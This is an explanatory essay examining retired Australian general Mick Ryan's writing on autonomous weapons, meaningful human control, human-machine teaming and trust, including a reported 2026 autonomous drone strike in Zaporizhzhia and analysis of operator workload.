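# Mick Ryan on autonomous weapons, human control and the ethics of military AI

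## Who is Mick Ryan, and what does human control of a weapon mean?

Mick Ryan is a retired Australian Army major general who writes about strategy, military technology and the war in Ukraine. Since 2017 he has often written about the role of robots and artificial intelligence in armies, and about how much of the decision to use force a person must keep once a weapon can find and attack targets by itself. Governments, soldiers and campaigners disagree about that question. Ryan approaches it as a former commander rather than a lawyer or philosopher, and he mostly discusses it in longer works about how armies learn and change.

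He served for 35 years. His biography at the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, lists deployments to East Timor, Iraq and southern Afghanistan and a posting as a strategist on the US Joint Staff in the Pentagon. According to Defence Connect, an Australian trade publication, he also commanded the Army's 1st Brigade and received membership of the Order of Australia for his leadership in a reconstruction task force in Afghanistan. In 2018 he took command of the Australian Defence College, which educates the country's military officers. He retired in February 2022, three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

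Ryan was still serving when The Strategy Bridge, an online journal, published three of his essays in December 2017 and January 2018. *Building a Future* (2017) gives seven reasons why armies would want to combine people with robots and AI, including the small or ageing populations of some countries and the likelihood that adversaries would do it anyway. *Integrating Humans and Machines* describes the forms this could take, and *Strategy, Ethics, and Trust Issues* discusses the difficulties, such as who is responsible when a robot uses force wrongly. In April 2018 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, published his longer study, *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces*. Ryan (2018) treated it as nearly certain that by mid-century ground forces would use tens of thousands of robots and that AI would shape their commanders' decisions.

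His book *War Transformed* came out nine days before the invasion of Ukraine. Ryan told Force India, in the interview *There is a Need for More Integration of Knowledge*, that teaching at the Defence College had convinced him of the need for a book that treated future war as a test of human intellect and creativity more than of technology. *White Sun War* (2023), a novel about a war over Taiwan, is weak evidence of what he believes, because a character's trust in a robot does not show that Ryan recommends one. *The War for Ukraine* followed in 2024. He has continued to visit Ukraine, most recently in October 2025 for *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, where he is also a fellow. Lowy made him its senior fellow for military studies in 2024. He writes several times a week on his Substack,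 *Futura Doctrina*, where he announced in July 2026 that he had finished a doctorate on the uses of historical military fiction.

Ryan also advises companies in the field he writes about. The Australian Army Research Centre names the US drone maker Skydio, the Australian defence venture capital firm Beaten Zone and the British defence-intelligence publisher Janes, along with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. Skydio's *National Security Advisory Board* page lists him among the experts who inform the company's strategy as it supplies "autonomous, reliable, and secure drones" to the US Department of Defense and its allies. Audiences are not always told about these roles. ChinaTalk's 2025 podcast interview *War* introduces him by his rank, books and newsletter, while Technology and Security's early 2026 podcast *Chaos and Interregnum* mentions advisory work for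 companies without naming any. Skydio gains when armies buy autonomous drones, and Ryan argues that Western armies are far too slow to adapt to them. However, he was already arguing for human-machine teams in 2017, when he was a serving officer.

### Degrees of autonomy

Hinote and Ryan write in *Empowering the Edge* (2024) that uncrewed systems, meaning vehicles and aircraft with nobody aboard, work in "remote-controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous operating modes". (Clint Hinote is a retired US Air Force general who led that service's planning for its future forces.) A single small attack drone can illustrate all three modes.

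At first the pilot steers the drone by hand, watching the camera picture and flying it by radio into a truck. The pilot makes every choice, and if jamming breaks the radio link, the drone is lost. With tracking software, the pilot marks the truck on the screen and the drone flies the last stretch alone, tracking the truck even if the radio link fails. Software guides the weapon, but a person has chosen the target. In the final version, the operator sends the drone to a stretch of road with a stored description of what an enemy vehicle looks like. The drone searches, picks out a truck and dives on it.

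Only the searching drone is an autonomous weapon as the term is used here, because once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Alexander (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Conscientious Centaurs* when he describes weapons that may kill "without final human judgment". Lethal autonomy is a narrower term for letting a machine choose to attack people. A ship's close-in gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself is an autonomous weapon, but it does not choose people to kill. A drone that searches for trucks is harder to classify, because attacking a truck can also kill its driver.

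Soldiers and lawyers describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop" of finding, deciding and striking. Suppose the searching drone has found its truck. If it sends back a picture and waits for the operator to press a key, the operator is in the loop, and strictly speaking the drone is no longer an autonomous weapon, since it cannot attack until somebody acts. If it reports the truck and will attack in ten seconds unless the operator cancels the strike, the operator is on the loop. If it attacks without approval and nobody can stop it, the human is out of the loop. These cases may differ by only a single software setting, and a person watching the drone from the road could not tell which one applied.

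The chosen level of human control also has to work in combat. Hinote and Ryan describe how Russian forces learned to cut the link between Ukrainian drones and their operators and to locate the operators' stations, which helped to thwart Ukraine's plans for its counter-offensive in the summer of 2023. They write that hardened radio links are one answer, but the extra cost and weight make them less practical for cheap drones. When the link is cut, an operator with ten seconds to intervene and a frozen picture is not really on the loop, and a drone that must wait for permission never gets it. One can infer from this account that jamming gives designers a reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone, though Hinote and Ryan do not recommend that in it.

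A person's place in the loop shows little about what they know or can do, so much of the debate is about another standard, meaningful human control. It requires that people understand a weapon, direct it and be able to limit its use of force. Zampaglione and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, list it with design constraints and oversight across a system's whole life as ways of reducing the dangers of military AI, within a body of norms that they call "contested and incomplete". People disagree about what satisfies the standard. On a strict reading, a person has to judge each attack. On a looser one, it is enough that a commander knows what the software will treat as a target and limits where and for how long the drone operates. The looser reading has some merit, because a drone searching for ten minutes over a patch of sea that holds only warships may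 be under firmer control than one whose operator approves three hundred blurred pictures in a shift.

Decision-support systems, which analyse information or propose options but leave the formal decision to a person, raise the same problem of the overworked operator. Much of this software is far removed from the decision to fire. The examples Ryan gave ChinaTalk were command platforms that keep the map current, show the range of each side's weapons and quickly war-game options for officers who are "tired, wet, hungry, and under threat". Other programs propose targets. The person who approves a strike is then in the loop by definition, but may do little more than confirm the software's suggestion. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Australian Army's journal, ask whether armies can keep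 human operators as anything more than "morally inert actioning devices".

Such software also broadens the idea of a human-machine team, in which people share tasks with robots or AI software. The Atlantic Council (2023), a think tank in Washington, urged the Pentagon to widen its definition of teaming to include decision-support programs that have no physical form. Ryan had already used a wider definition in the second Strategy Bridge essay, which gives human-AI teams the same standing as human-robot teams.

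### War as a human activity

Ryan's views rest on a distinction he takes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, between war's nature, which endures, and its character, which changes. In the first Strategy Bridge essay, war's nature consists of politics, human beings, uncertainty and a contest of wills. Its character is how people fight in a given period, and misreading it can be ruinous. Ryan gives the example of the Prussian generals of 1806, who used one of Frederick the Great's favourite tactics against Napoleon's new way of war and lost. He expects human-machine teams to change war's character, as Napoleon did, but not its nature.

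Ryan made the same point about AI to Force India, but with a time limit: "For at least the foreseeable future, war will remain a human activity." He dropped the limit when he told ChinaTalk, "If you take the human out of it, it's not war by definition." His reason was that people develop and employ weapons, whether the weapon is a longbow, an atomic bomb or AI. The second claim is slightly different because it is a definition. Unlike a forecast, it can't turn out wrong, so less follows from it about what armies will actually do.

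He also holds that machines extend people. On the Technology and Security podcast, he pointed to the growing number of drones for each soldier in Ukraine: "You're not replacing people, you're extending human capacity." His older essays, however, suggest that machines could replace some soldiers. In the second Strategy Bridge essay, he wrote that one person might control a whole fleet of air and ground machines, which would give a small army mass it could not otherwise have, and that combat units might then need significantly fewer people. The third Strategy Bridge essay allows that robots may displace many lower-ranking soldiers. These views are consistent with his later remark if he means that machines extend the army or the people who stay in it, rather than the soldiers who lose their jobs. Some of his early arithmetic was also loose. The first essay equates the price of one high-end helicopter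 with that of a million quadcopters at about $1,000 each, which would put the helicopter at $1 billion, though Ryan did call the comparison simplistic.

Ryan also does not think that a new machine transforms war by itself. He told ChinaTalk that drones have mostly extended what armies already did, and that soldiers still have to take ground. He and Hinote wrote that drones "by themselves" are not transforming war, and that the transformation comes when armies connect them to digital command systems that reach far down the ranks and to networks of civilian and military sensors. By 2026 Ryan was placing more emphasis on organisation. He told Technology and Security that the front-line Ukrainian brigades he visits have one or two drone battalions each, while the Australian Army has one for the entire force, and he sees Ukrainian tactics changing along with the structure. This part of his premise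 has the most evidence behind it, because it rests on units he has seen rather than on the meaning of a word.

None of it establishes who should approve an attack. A war can be human in every respect Ryan lists even if a machine picks the targets. Politicians still start it for political ends, people build and launch the weapons, and people die. This is true of both the drone that searches the road with nobody watching and the one a pilot steers by hand.

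In *Integrating Humans and Machines*, Ryan reports Thomas Adams's 2001 argument that tactical warfare may become the business of machines and entirely unsuitable for people. Ryan does not reject the argument, but replies that if war's nature endures, humans will still have a role in "policy, strategy, and campaigning". On this view, war could keep its human nature without any person at the point where the weapon strikes. Ryan made a similar point to ChinaTalk in 2025. He said that computers in close-in guns and air-defence systems have made short-term engagement decisions for a very long time, and that the range of tactical decisions they make will keep growing. He expected humans to keep deciding the big questions, such as whether to go to war and whether to end one.

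The idea of extending people can lead to the same result. A soldier can watch one drone all the way to its target, but with forty drones, most will be flying unwatched at any moment. The more a machine multiplies a person's reach, the less of that person's judgment goes into each strike. Ryan does not draw this conclusion, but his premise does not rule it out.

Holding people responsible does not close the gap either. In *Strategy, Ethics, and Trust Issues* Ryan insisted that humans, for the foreseeable future at least, "must remain responsible for the actions of robots and autonomous systems". But an officer can be responsible for a minefield without approving each explosion, and the same could be true of a drone that chose which truck to attack. Ryan saw that approval was a separate matter. In the next paragraph he wrote that armies would have to decide "who, or what, makes the decision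 for a robot to kill", and he left that question undecided in the essay.

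## Does Ryan think machines should be allowed to choose whom to kill?

Ryan's early essays never say plainly whether machines should be allowed to choose whom to kill. He predicts that armies will hand such decisions to machines, and he reports others' arguments that robots could fight more humanely than soldiers. He comes nearest to a recommendation in *Strategy, Ethics, and Trust Issues*, a 2018 essay in The Strategy Bridge, where he writes that some situations may develop so quickly that "we would want to entrust our robots and systems to make critical decisions". He does not say that killing is one of those decisions, but the sentence before is about who or what decides that a robot should kill. He then cites Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, who write on robot ethics, for the point that a robot may lose much of its usefulness if a soldier has to watch everything it does.

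Ryan's criticism of military planning in the same essay points the same way. Armies usually fit uncrewed systems into plans designed around people, which he calls "unnecessarily self-limiting" because it ties operations to the limits of human performance. He wants future plans to go beyond those limits, but he leaves open how far they should go where killing is concerned.

### The case he made in 2017

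Ryan makes his fuller argument in *Building a Future*, the December 2017 essay. Three of its seven propositions relate to lethal autonomy, and his commitment varies a good deal from one to the next, and even within a paragraph.

Ryan himself states that lethal autonomous robots "can reduce threats to humans in military forces", but the paragraph under that heading is mostly a forecast, with little about soldiers' safety. He writes in The Strategy Bridge that armies have become more willing to delegate decisions as machines have become more reliable, and that many will face "increasing temptation" to delegate more or else lose to opponents who do. He adds that this may be an existential matter for some. His example is a Russian plan for remote-controlled and autonomous robots to supply 30% of the country's combat power by 2030. The plan is weaker evidence than it appears, because Russia could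 reach 30% with remote-controlled robots alone and never let a machine choose a target.

The forecast about adversaries rests on the fact that robots and AI are cheap compared with nuclear weapons or heavy conventional arms, so small states and armed groups can get them. Ryan points to the Islamic State, which used armed and unarmed ground and air vehicles in Mosul, and says no existing ethical or legal framework prevented it. He quotes the historian Ian Morris, who wrote that once robots that react in nanoseconds start killing humans who react in milliseconds, "there will be no more debate". Ryan concludes that armies will put AI into weapons because they "will fear that if they do not, their enemies will".

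Ryan is more careful on ethics, writing in his heading only that robots "might" be an ethical preference in future. He attributes to "some experts in robotics" the view that lethal autonomous robots may be ethically preferable to human fighters. He also cites the defence scholar Elinor Sloan's view that such machines are unlikely to cause the excessive suffering of nuclear and chemical weapons, though this is a low standard that rifles also meet. He endorses only one claim outright, that wider use of robots could reduce the number of people killed in war, which he calls "a compelling argument". He then says it is possible that robots will behave more humanely than soldiers, because they need no instinct for self-preservation and so need not shoot first, and because fear and hysteria are unlikely to affect their judgment.

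Ryan calls these hopes "aspirations" and contrasts them with two failures. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another. In 2016, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist abuse within a day of its launch. Ryan takes both as signs that engineers still have a lot to do to reduce bias in AI, and that human understanding and oversight "will be an ongoing requirement". Bias seems the wrong word for either case, because the trading programs interacted faster than people could step in, and Tay's users set out to corrupt it. Opposing armies would create both conditions on purpose, so the examples are more relevant to war than Ryan's point about bias suggests.

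### Does an enemy's choice justify one's own?

In his sentence about fear, Ryan predicts how armies will behave, and a reader can accept that prediction and still think the behaviour is a mistake. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, makes nearly the same prediction as a warning, worrying that battlefield incentives "will completely push aside human targeting".

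The forecast needs several more premises to become a justification. The enemy's autonomous weapons must give it a serious advantage. There must be no better way to reduce that advantage, such as guns and nets, or autonomous defences that fire only at other machines. The gain must be worth the lives of the people the weapons will kill by mistake. Ryan's 2017 essay supports only the first of these premises, mostly through Morris's line about reaction times.

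The contest of reaction speed that Morris describes does exist in missile defence, because nobody can aim by hand at a missile seconds away. It is a poor description of a drone attacking a parked truck, which will not shoot back. In Ukraine, the pressure to delegate seems to come more from jamming, which cuts the pilot's link to the drone, than from the need to react faster than enemy machines. Speed is a much better reason to let machines shoot at incoming missiles and drones than to let them shoot at people.

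The argument is strongest for a country like Ukraine, which is fighting a larger invader that could end its existence as a state. That is presumably what Ryan meant by an existential issue. An army choosing equipment in peacetime has more time to look for other answers, although it may be too late if it waits for war to start. Both sides can also use the argument, since Russia and Ukraine can each truthfully cite the other's experiments as a reason for their own.

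Ryan ends his 2018 essay by granting that adversaries may not share Western worries about responsibility and control, but he insists that "the nature of Western democratic society demands that these are addressed" while armies develop the technology. In his view, an opponent's lack of scruples does not justify abandoning one's own. He does not say what an army should do if addressing these worries means losing.

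### Would a robot without fear shoot fewer of the wrong people?

Both of the humanitarian gains in Ryan's 2017 essay come mainly from using uncrewed systems, and an army can have them without letting a machine choose whom to kill. One gain is that fewer soldiers die. The other is that a robot can wait before firing. If a car comes too fast towards a soldier at a checkpoint, he may die if he waits to see who is inside, so he fires. A robot could wait, because its owners would lose only a machine, and some families would be alive as a result. But this benefit comes from having no soldier at the checkpoint, so a robot controlled by a pilot in a bunker five kilometres away could wait just as long.

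Lethal autonomy adds military advantages. The weapon still works when the radio does not, it reacts faster, and one person can launch more of them. Ryan's essay does not separate these advantages from the ethical ones, which makes the ethical case for autonomous weapons look stronger than it is.

One possible advantage he describes concerns the machine's judgment. He suggests that robots may take in more sensory information than people can, without distorting it to fit existing beliefs. He cites no trial that compared robots with soldiers, so this remains a hypothesis about future machines.

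*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) offers a test case. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

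Fear may have played some part, since Ramos recalls the unease in his squad leaders' voices. But he describes a decision based on the evidence he had, all of which supported the same conclusion. A machine without fear could have made the same mistake from the same reports. Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. This supports Ryan's hypothesis, but it also supports using software to inform an officer who still makes the decision.

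Ramos does not want machines to decide whom to kill. A child crouching at the roadside may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from context and behaviour, while a computer matches pixels against learned patterns. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but that in close combat on the ground AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do". One battle cannot prove that the limit is structural. Machine perception keeps improving, and in Ramos's own story an experienced officer with elite troops and air support got it wrong. His distinction between places is more useful. A machine's lack of fear helps little if it cannot tell a rifle from a broom, and how well a weapon discriminates, meaning how well it tells lawful targets from everyone else, depends heavily on where it is and what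 else is there.

### Fewer deaths in each war, and possibly more wars

Ryan found the claim that robots could reduce the number of people killed compelling, but it doesn't account for the possibility that governments might start more wars. The second essay he wrote after that one helps to show this gap. If robots halve the deaths in an average war but governments start three wars instead of one, total deaths rise by 50%.

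In *Strategy, Ethics, and Trust Issues*, Ryan warns that robots and advanced AI may lower the "barrier for entry" to war. They could make it easier for a country to fight, or to follow aggressive policies that provoke others. This might violate, or at least significantly alter, *jus ad bellum*, the body of rules on when a state may go to war. Ryan quotes the American strategist Steven Metz, who wrote in 2014 that a future president would find it easier to send a mostly robotic unit abroad and keep it there, and that this could tempt the United States into conflicts it would otherwise avoid. Metz also thought that such a force could help with deterrence. Ryan takes Metz's warning seriously, writing that he "summed up the challenge for policy makers".

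The warning about civil-military relations is also Ryan's, and he is surer of it. He thinks it "almost certain" that an army strengthened by human-machine teams will put those relations under stress, because autonomous systems let a force respond exceptionally fast. A minister cannot easily restrain an exchange of fire that ends before the ministry hears of it. Ryan says the military has to assure the government and the public that such a force still obeys national policy at all times.

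The difficulty also arises when an individual robot must follow rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. These rules begin in national policy, and Ryan observes that they are more complex than Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A robot given contradictory instructions may do something nobody wanted. Soldiers can make mistakes with such instructions too, but a whole fleet of robots running the same software may repeat one robot's mistake.

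Ryan presents these warnings as problems for armies to solve if they want to "successfully exploit" human-machine teams, not as reasons to oppose the weapons. But the warnings undercut his earlier optimism about casualties, and he never discusses the two together.

### What changed after 2018

Ryan's language became a little stronger in *How to Plan for the Coming Era of Human-Machine Teaming* (Defense One, April 2018), shifting from temptation to necessity. He wrote that the speed of AI's development would move more and more functions beyond human comprehension, and that these "may have to be delegated to autonomous systems out of necessity". The passage is about coping with floods of data and does not mention killing. He opened the article with the Hague conference of 1899, where the powers agreed to a five-year moratorium on attacking from the air. By his account they declined to renew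 it in 1907, having seen what aircraft could do, and he thought it "highly probable" that robotics and AI would go the same way. His history is slightly wrong, because the 1907 conference did adopt a new declaration, but his point still holds, since France, Germany, Russia and Japan did not sign it.

Ryan seems to have left the question open in *War Transformed* (2022). According to *#WavellReviews ‘War Transformed’*, a review on the British military website Wavell Room, one of the book's six themes is that ethics will be a key part of decisions by human-machine teams. The reviewers liked the book but complained that it "exhaustively lists everything without really committing to anything". They admitted that this was unfair, since Ryan had anticipated the criticism, but it would be a fair criticism of his treatment of lethal autonomy.

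The war in Ukraine gave Ryan working systems to write about. Introducing his 2024 report with Clint Hinote in *Uncrewed Systems and the Transformation of U.S. Warfighting Capacity*, he wrote that uncrewed systems were disrupting how combatants think about "risk, cost and authority". In the 2025 ChinaTalk interview, he appealed to precedent, treating tactical delegation as something armies already did. This is the clearest change in his position since 2017, and it makes him sound more comfortable with machines that choose targets. But the precedent is limited, because the guns and air-defence systems he had in mind mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft.

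### The forecasts and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Ryan gave no date for his prediction that armies would be tempted to delegate, which makes it hard to prove wrong. For much of the war in Ukraine it had not come true. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", mainly because the AI was not good enough. CSIS set a high bar for autonomy, requiring a system to pursue goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A drone that can recognise one kind of object and dive on it would not meet this definition but would still be an autonomous weapon.

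Such a drone appears to have killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times reported the case on 24 August, and its findings are set out by two independent Russian outlets in Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). About six Molniya drones were flying together towards a petrol station, and none was transmitting a radio signal. Their operators had programmed them to go there, and software trained to recognise propane tanks was to pick the exact target on the last stretch. One drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

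The evidence that the drones were autonomous is good but comes from one side. Ukrainian officials and investigators examined the wreckage and found cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. They also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the module was unencrypted, and the investigators said it held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack. Reporters from the newspaper photographed modules in two other wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But as Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

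Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths, The Insider reports. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, calls it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons "against civilians", but also says that the civilians were not the target. Bondar's wording fits the facts better, because the drone was choosing among objects and no person or machine chose the three people who died. A person did choose the petrol station, and Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime, whether a person or a machine does the aiming.

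Much as Ryan forecast in 2017, a hostile state has put target selection into a cheap weapon using a part that anyone can buy from a reseller. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are also testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, though no deaths have been reported there. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article, describes Ukrainian Hornet drones striking supply routes in June "without human intervention". It also says that operators programmed the drones to lock on to targets, which could mean that people had chosen the targets first. That would match Meduza's account, in which both armies had until then used machine vision on a large scale only to finish attacks on targets an operator had picked.

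Western governments have not so far let machines decide whom to kill, at least officially. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes American programmes that let AI detect, identify and navigate but leave the decision to use force to people. This is weak evidence against Ryan's forecast, which was about armies facing defeat by opponents who delegate more. American forces are not in that position. Armies can also delegate much more than their formal rules suggest. A Cipher Brief paper on Ukraine's front line examines what happens when armies nominally keep a human in the loop but send that person more targets than anyone could review.

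The strike is less useful for judging whether robots fight more humanely. One failed attack cannot show that machines are worse than people at telling civilians from military targets, and pilots with a clear picture have killed many civilians in this war. The fault seems to have been in steering rather than recognition. The drone's lack of fear made no difference, because a remote pilot would have been in no danger either. But a pilot would have had a chance to see people running for shelter, as Moffett says these three were, and to turn away. Nobody could do that here because the drone had no antenna. Leaving out the antenna protects such a weapon from jamming but also rules out human oversight after launch. The oversight Ryan called for in 2017 would therefore have had to come before launch, from whoever decided that a petrol station in a city was a suitable place to send the drone.

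## Which decisions does Ryan reserve for humans, and when should soldiers trust machines?

In early 2026, Miah Hammond-Errey, host of the Technology and Security podcast, asked Ryan about the ethical and strategic risks of AI. His reply was his clearest answer about which decisions belong to people. He was content for AI to run wargames, offer options, extend people's thinking about strategy and diagnose problems, but he said it must not make "the final big decisions" on strategy and policy. He also said AI should never have any control over nuclear weapons.

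His main reason is that AI has no stake in the result. It doesn't have to worry about its own survival or about relatives who might suffer, and Ryan thinks it will never have empathy. On nuclear weapons, he added that people, for all their stupidity, have avoided a nuclear holocaust for 81 years. That record doesn't prove that people are reliable, since they may just have been lucky, and it doesn't show how a machine would have done. It is still a fair reason for caution, because a mistake with nuclear weapons can't be undone.

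The rule is about national decisions and does not settle who approves each strike. Hammond-Errey had asked about proportionality and acceptable casualties as well as escalation. Proportionality, or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain, comes up whenever a commander orders an attack that could hurt them. But Ryan's answer was about "large scale decisions about nations". His closing statement that "humans must make the decision" probably doesn't extend to individual drone strikes, though the words alone could cover them. The year before, he had told ChinaTalk that he expected computers to make more of the tactical decisions.

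However, Ryan's reason also applies to decisions he would let machines make. Software that picks out a truck as a target has no relatives, just like a machine deciding on a war. If having no stake disqualifies a machine from deciding on a war, he needs another argument for letting it decide about the truck's driver. The obvious one is that a mistake about going to war could do far more harm, but he did not offer it.

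The rule also leaves AI with a lot of influence over the big decisions. Earlier in the conversation Ryan had said that good strategy always starts with an honest diagnosis, and he would give AI a role in diagnosis. Suppose software assesses that a neighbour's military exercise is cover for an invasion, and suggests three responses to the cabinet. The ministers make the final decision, but the software has identified the threat and drawn up their options. Ryan recognised part of this problem in 2018, when he wrote in his third essay for The Strategy Bridge that AI might correct for the fatigue and bias of human strategists, but might also be "comfortable" with strategies that breach its users' values. He wanted policy makers and senior officers to decide how much AI should influence them.

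### Losing the skill of thinking

A person who makes the final decision has to be able to tell when the machine's advice is bad, and Ryan fears that people will lose this ability. He told Technology and Security that the hope is for AI to help people search for information and develop and analyse more courses of action. He thinks the reality may be closer to social media, where in his view people have given up trying to tell real from fake. He says future generations may "subcontract their cognition" to AI, and he compares thinking to a language, which people lose if they don't practise it. He wants armies to build up critical thinking while they adopt AI planning tools, but he gave no particular method, saying only that they "somehow" need the systems to do it.

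*AI and Critical Thinking* (Hoffman, 2026), a guest article on Ryan's Substack, applies the same worry to recruitment. Hoffman argues that students who rely on generative AI at university may become officers with "flabby thinking", less able to challenge the software's output. He cites a Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University study that linked AI use to "diminished critical reflection", and a small MIT study with similar results, though he grants that the MIT study was not conclusive. Neither study tested officers making military decisions. Hoffman is still fairly optimistic, and expects well-prepared officers with AI to outperform those without it.

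### What trust in a machine requires

Ryan's views on trust come mostly from his 2017 and 2018 work on human-machine teams. He wrote his 2018 study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments as groundwork for more detailed planning, covering the people, equipment, training and doctrine allied armies would need over the next five years and out to 2030. In a Defense One article from the same month as the study, he divided the subject into human-robot teams, human-AI teams and human augmentation.

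In a human-robot team, machines take over dull, dirty or dangerous work such as repairing vehicles and moving supplies, and in combat they add to a small army's numbers. Human-AI teams deal with information. Ryan thought that sensors were producing more of it than staff could absorb and that the human decision maker was becoming the slowest part of the process. Software would therefore condense the information for tired planners and handle routine jobs like resupply. Augmentation changes the soldier's body. Ryan's second essay for The Strategy Bridge discusses powered exoskeletons that add strength, and brain implants that might one day improve memory or help soldiers analyse their options.

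All of these depend on trust, which Ryan called "perhaps the most important challenge" in the third essay for The Strategy Bridge. An infantryman has to trust a robot in a dangerous place, and a soldier with an implant has to trust the device in his body. Commanders have to settle how far to trust AI with decisions about their people, including those about "saving and taking lives". Ryan does not define trust or say how much is enough, but his examples suggest what he thinks it depends on.

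Reliability is the most basic condition for trust. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned in South Africa, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. Ryan cites the case in asking about consent and whether armies should warn soldiers that the machines beside them may be defective.

People also need to understand what a machine is set to do, and the machine needs to recognize what they intend. Ryan's example is a type of airline accident in which the crew were trying to stay on the glide slope, the path down to the runway, while the flight computer was set to abandon the landing and climb. Such a conflict can be dangerous even when all the equipment works. He concludes that armies need to train people well and use machines that better recognize their users' aims. He also expects officer education to change once armies use machines that learn.

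Ryan suggests mission command as a partial model for this relationship. Under mission command, a superior sets the aim and the subordinate decides how to achieve it. A captain can trust a lieutenant to do this because she has watched him in training, can ask how he understood her order, and expects him to notice if it stops making sense. A drone might carry out its instructions more dependably than the lieutenant without giving her any of these reasons to trust it. Ryan acknowledges that mission command does not fully solve this problem.

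In *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) explain why the comparison is weak. They interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert, and considered the interviews alongside earlier research on trust. Soldiers trust one another partly for qualities such as integrity and loyalty. A machine cannot return loyalty, so people judge it by whether it is reliable, predictable and useful, and they forgive its failures less readily than a person's.

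Explanations do not seem to make up for poor reliability. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes research in which people lost confidence in a robot after it made a mistake, even when it was transparent about its reasoning. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, argues that making AI explain itself produces ineffective teams, and that people do better when they learn to recognise patterns in its behaviour. If so, soldiers will gain the understanding Ryan wants mostly by watching a machine succeed and fail in many conditions, and less through lessons on how it works.

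### One operator and sixty drones

In 2018 Ryan worried about overloading soldiers. He wrote in Defense One that an infantryman who had to look after several air and ground vehicles while fighting alongside other people would face a "severe cognitive load". His Strategy Bridge essay made reducing that load a key objective. Six years later, he and Clint Hinote wanted one person to direct many drones at once.

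Hinote and Ryan point out that a large proportion of uncrewed systems still need at least one operator each, and often more. They consider this too expensive, hard to staff, and dangerous because the enemy can find and attack the operators. As a solution, they recommend that the Pentagon experiment with software that lets drones work together as a swarm "under the oversight of an individual or small team".

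Hinote and Ryan also want junior leaders to have more authority. In Ukraine, they write, it takes about three to five minutes to detect and engage a target. A lieutenant at the front can now see much of the same digital information as headquarters, and knows better what is happening around him. If he has to ask permission, the target may be gone by the time he gets it. They would let front-line leaders command drones under general direction from above, and complain that many American military leaders do not really believe in mission command.

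When they write about trust, they mostly mean trust between people. They say militaries get more from the technology when there is trust "up and down the chain of command", and they want training that builds it between superiors and subordinates. They also say soldiers must learn to partner with machines, not just use them. But a colonel's trust in a lieutenant gives the lieutenant no reason to trust his drones. The report makes a much fuller case for the colonel giving authority to the lieutenant than for the lieutenant handing some of it to software, as he may then do. They say leaders should be able to control their drones "as needed", which leaves open whether someone has to approve each attack.

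Suppose, using invented numbers, that one operator has 60 drones and each finds a possible target within the same five minutes. The operator would have an average of five seconds per target to look at the picture, decide whether the man in it is a soldier or a farmer, check who else is nearby, and approve or reject the attack.

Even five seconds is generous, because it assumes that targets appear at regular intervals and that the operator has nothing else to do. If a proper look takes 30 seconds, he will check ten targets while the other 50 drones circle and run down their batteries. Hinote and Ryan expect some drones in a swarm to be scouts or decoys, but if 20 of the 60 were unarmed, the operator would still have only seven and a half seconds for each of the rest.

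An army could respond by adding operators. Six operators with ten drones each would have 30 seconds per target, and the army would still need only a tenth as many people as it would with one pilot per drone. It could also let the operator approve targets in groups, which is reasonable for ten tanks in a column but not for ten men in different streets. If the drones attacked unless the operator objected, he would have no more time to decide, and a drone would fire instead of waiting when he was too slow.

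That leaves the looser kind of human control, in which people set limits before launch and the drones then find and attack targets on their own. Those people may have hours to think instead of five seconds, but they cannot know who will walk down the road after launch.

Hinote and Ryan do not choose between these arrangements. Keeping the five-second approval and treating it as human judgment would be the worst choice.

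### Can education prevent misplaced trust?

Ryan's usual remedy is education. He told Technology and Security that basic literacy in new technologies is fundamental to leadership, and that he had set up "technology for strategists" courses when he ran military education. Education would have to guard against both relying on a machine when it is wrong and ignoring it when it is right.

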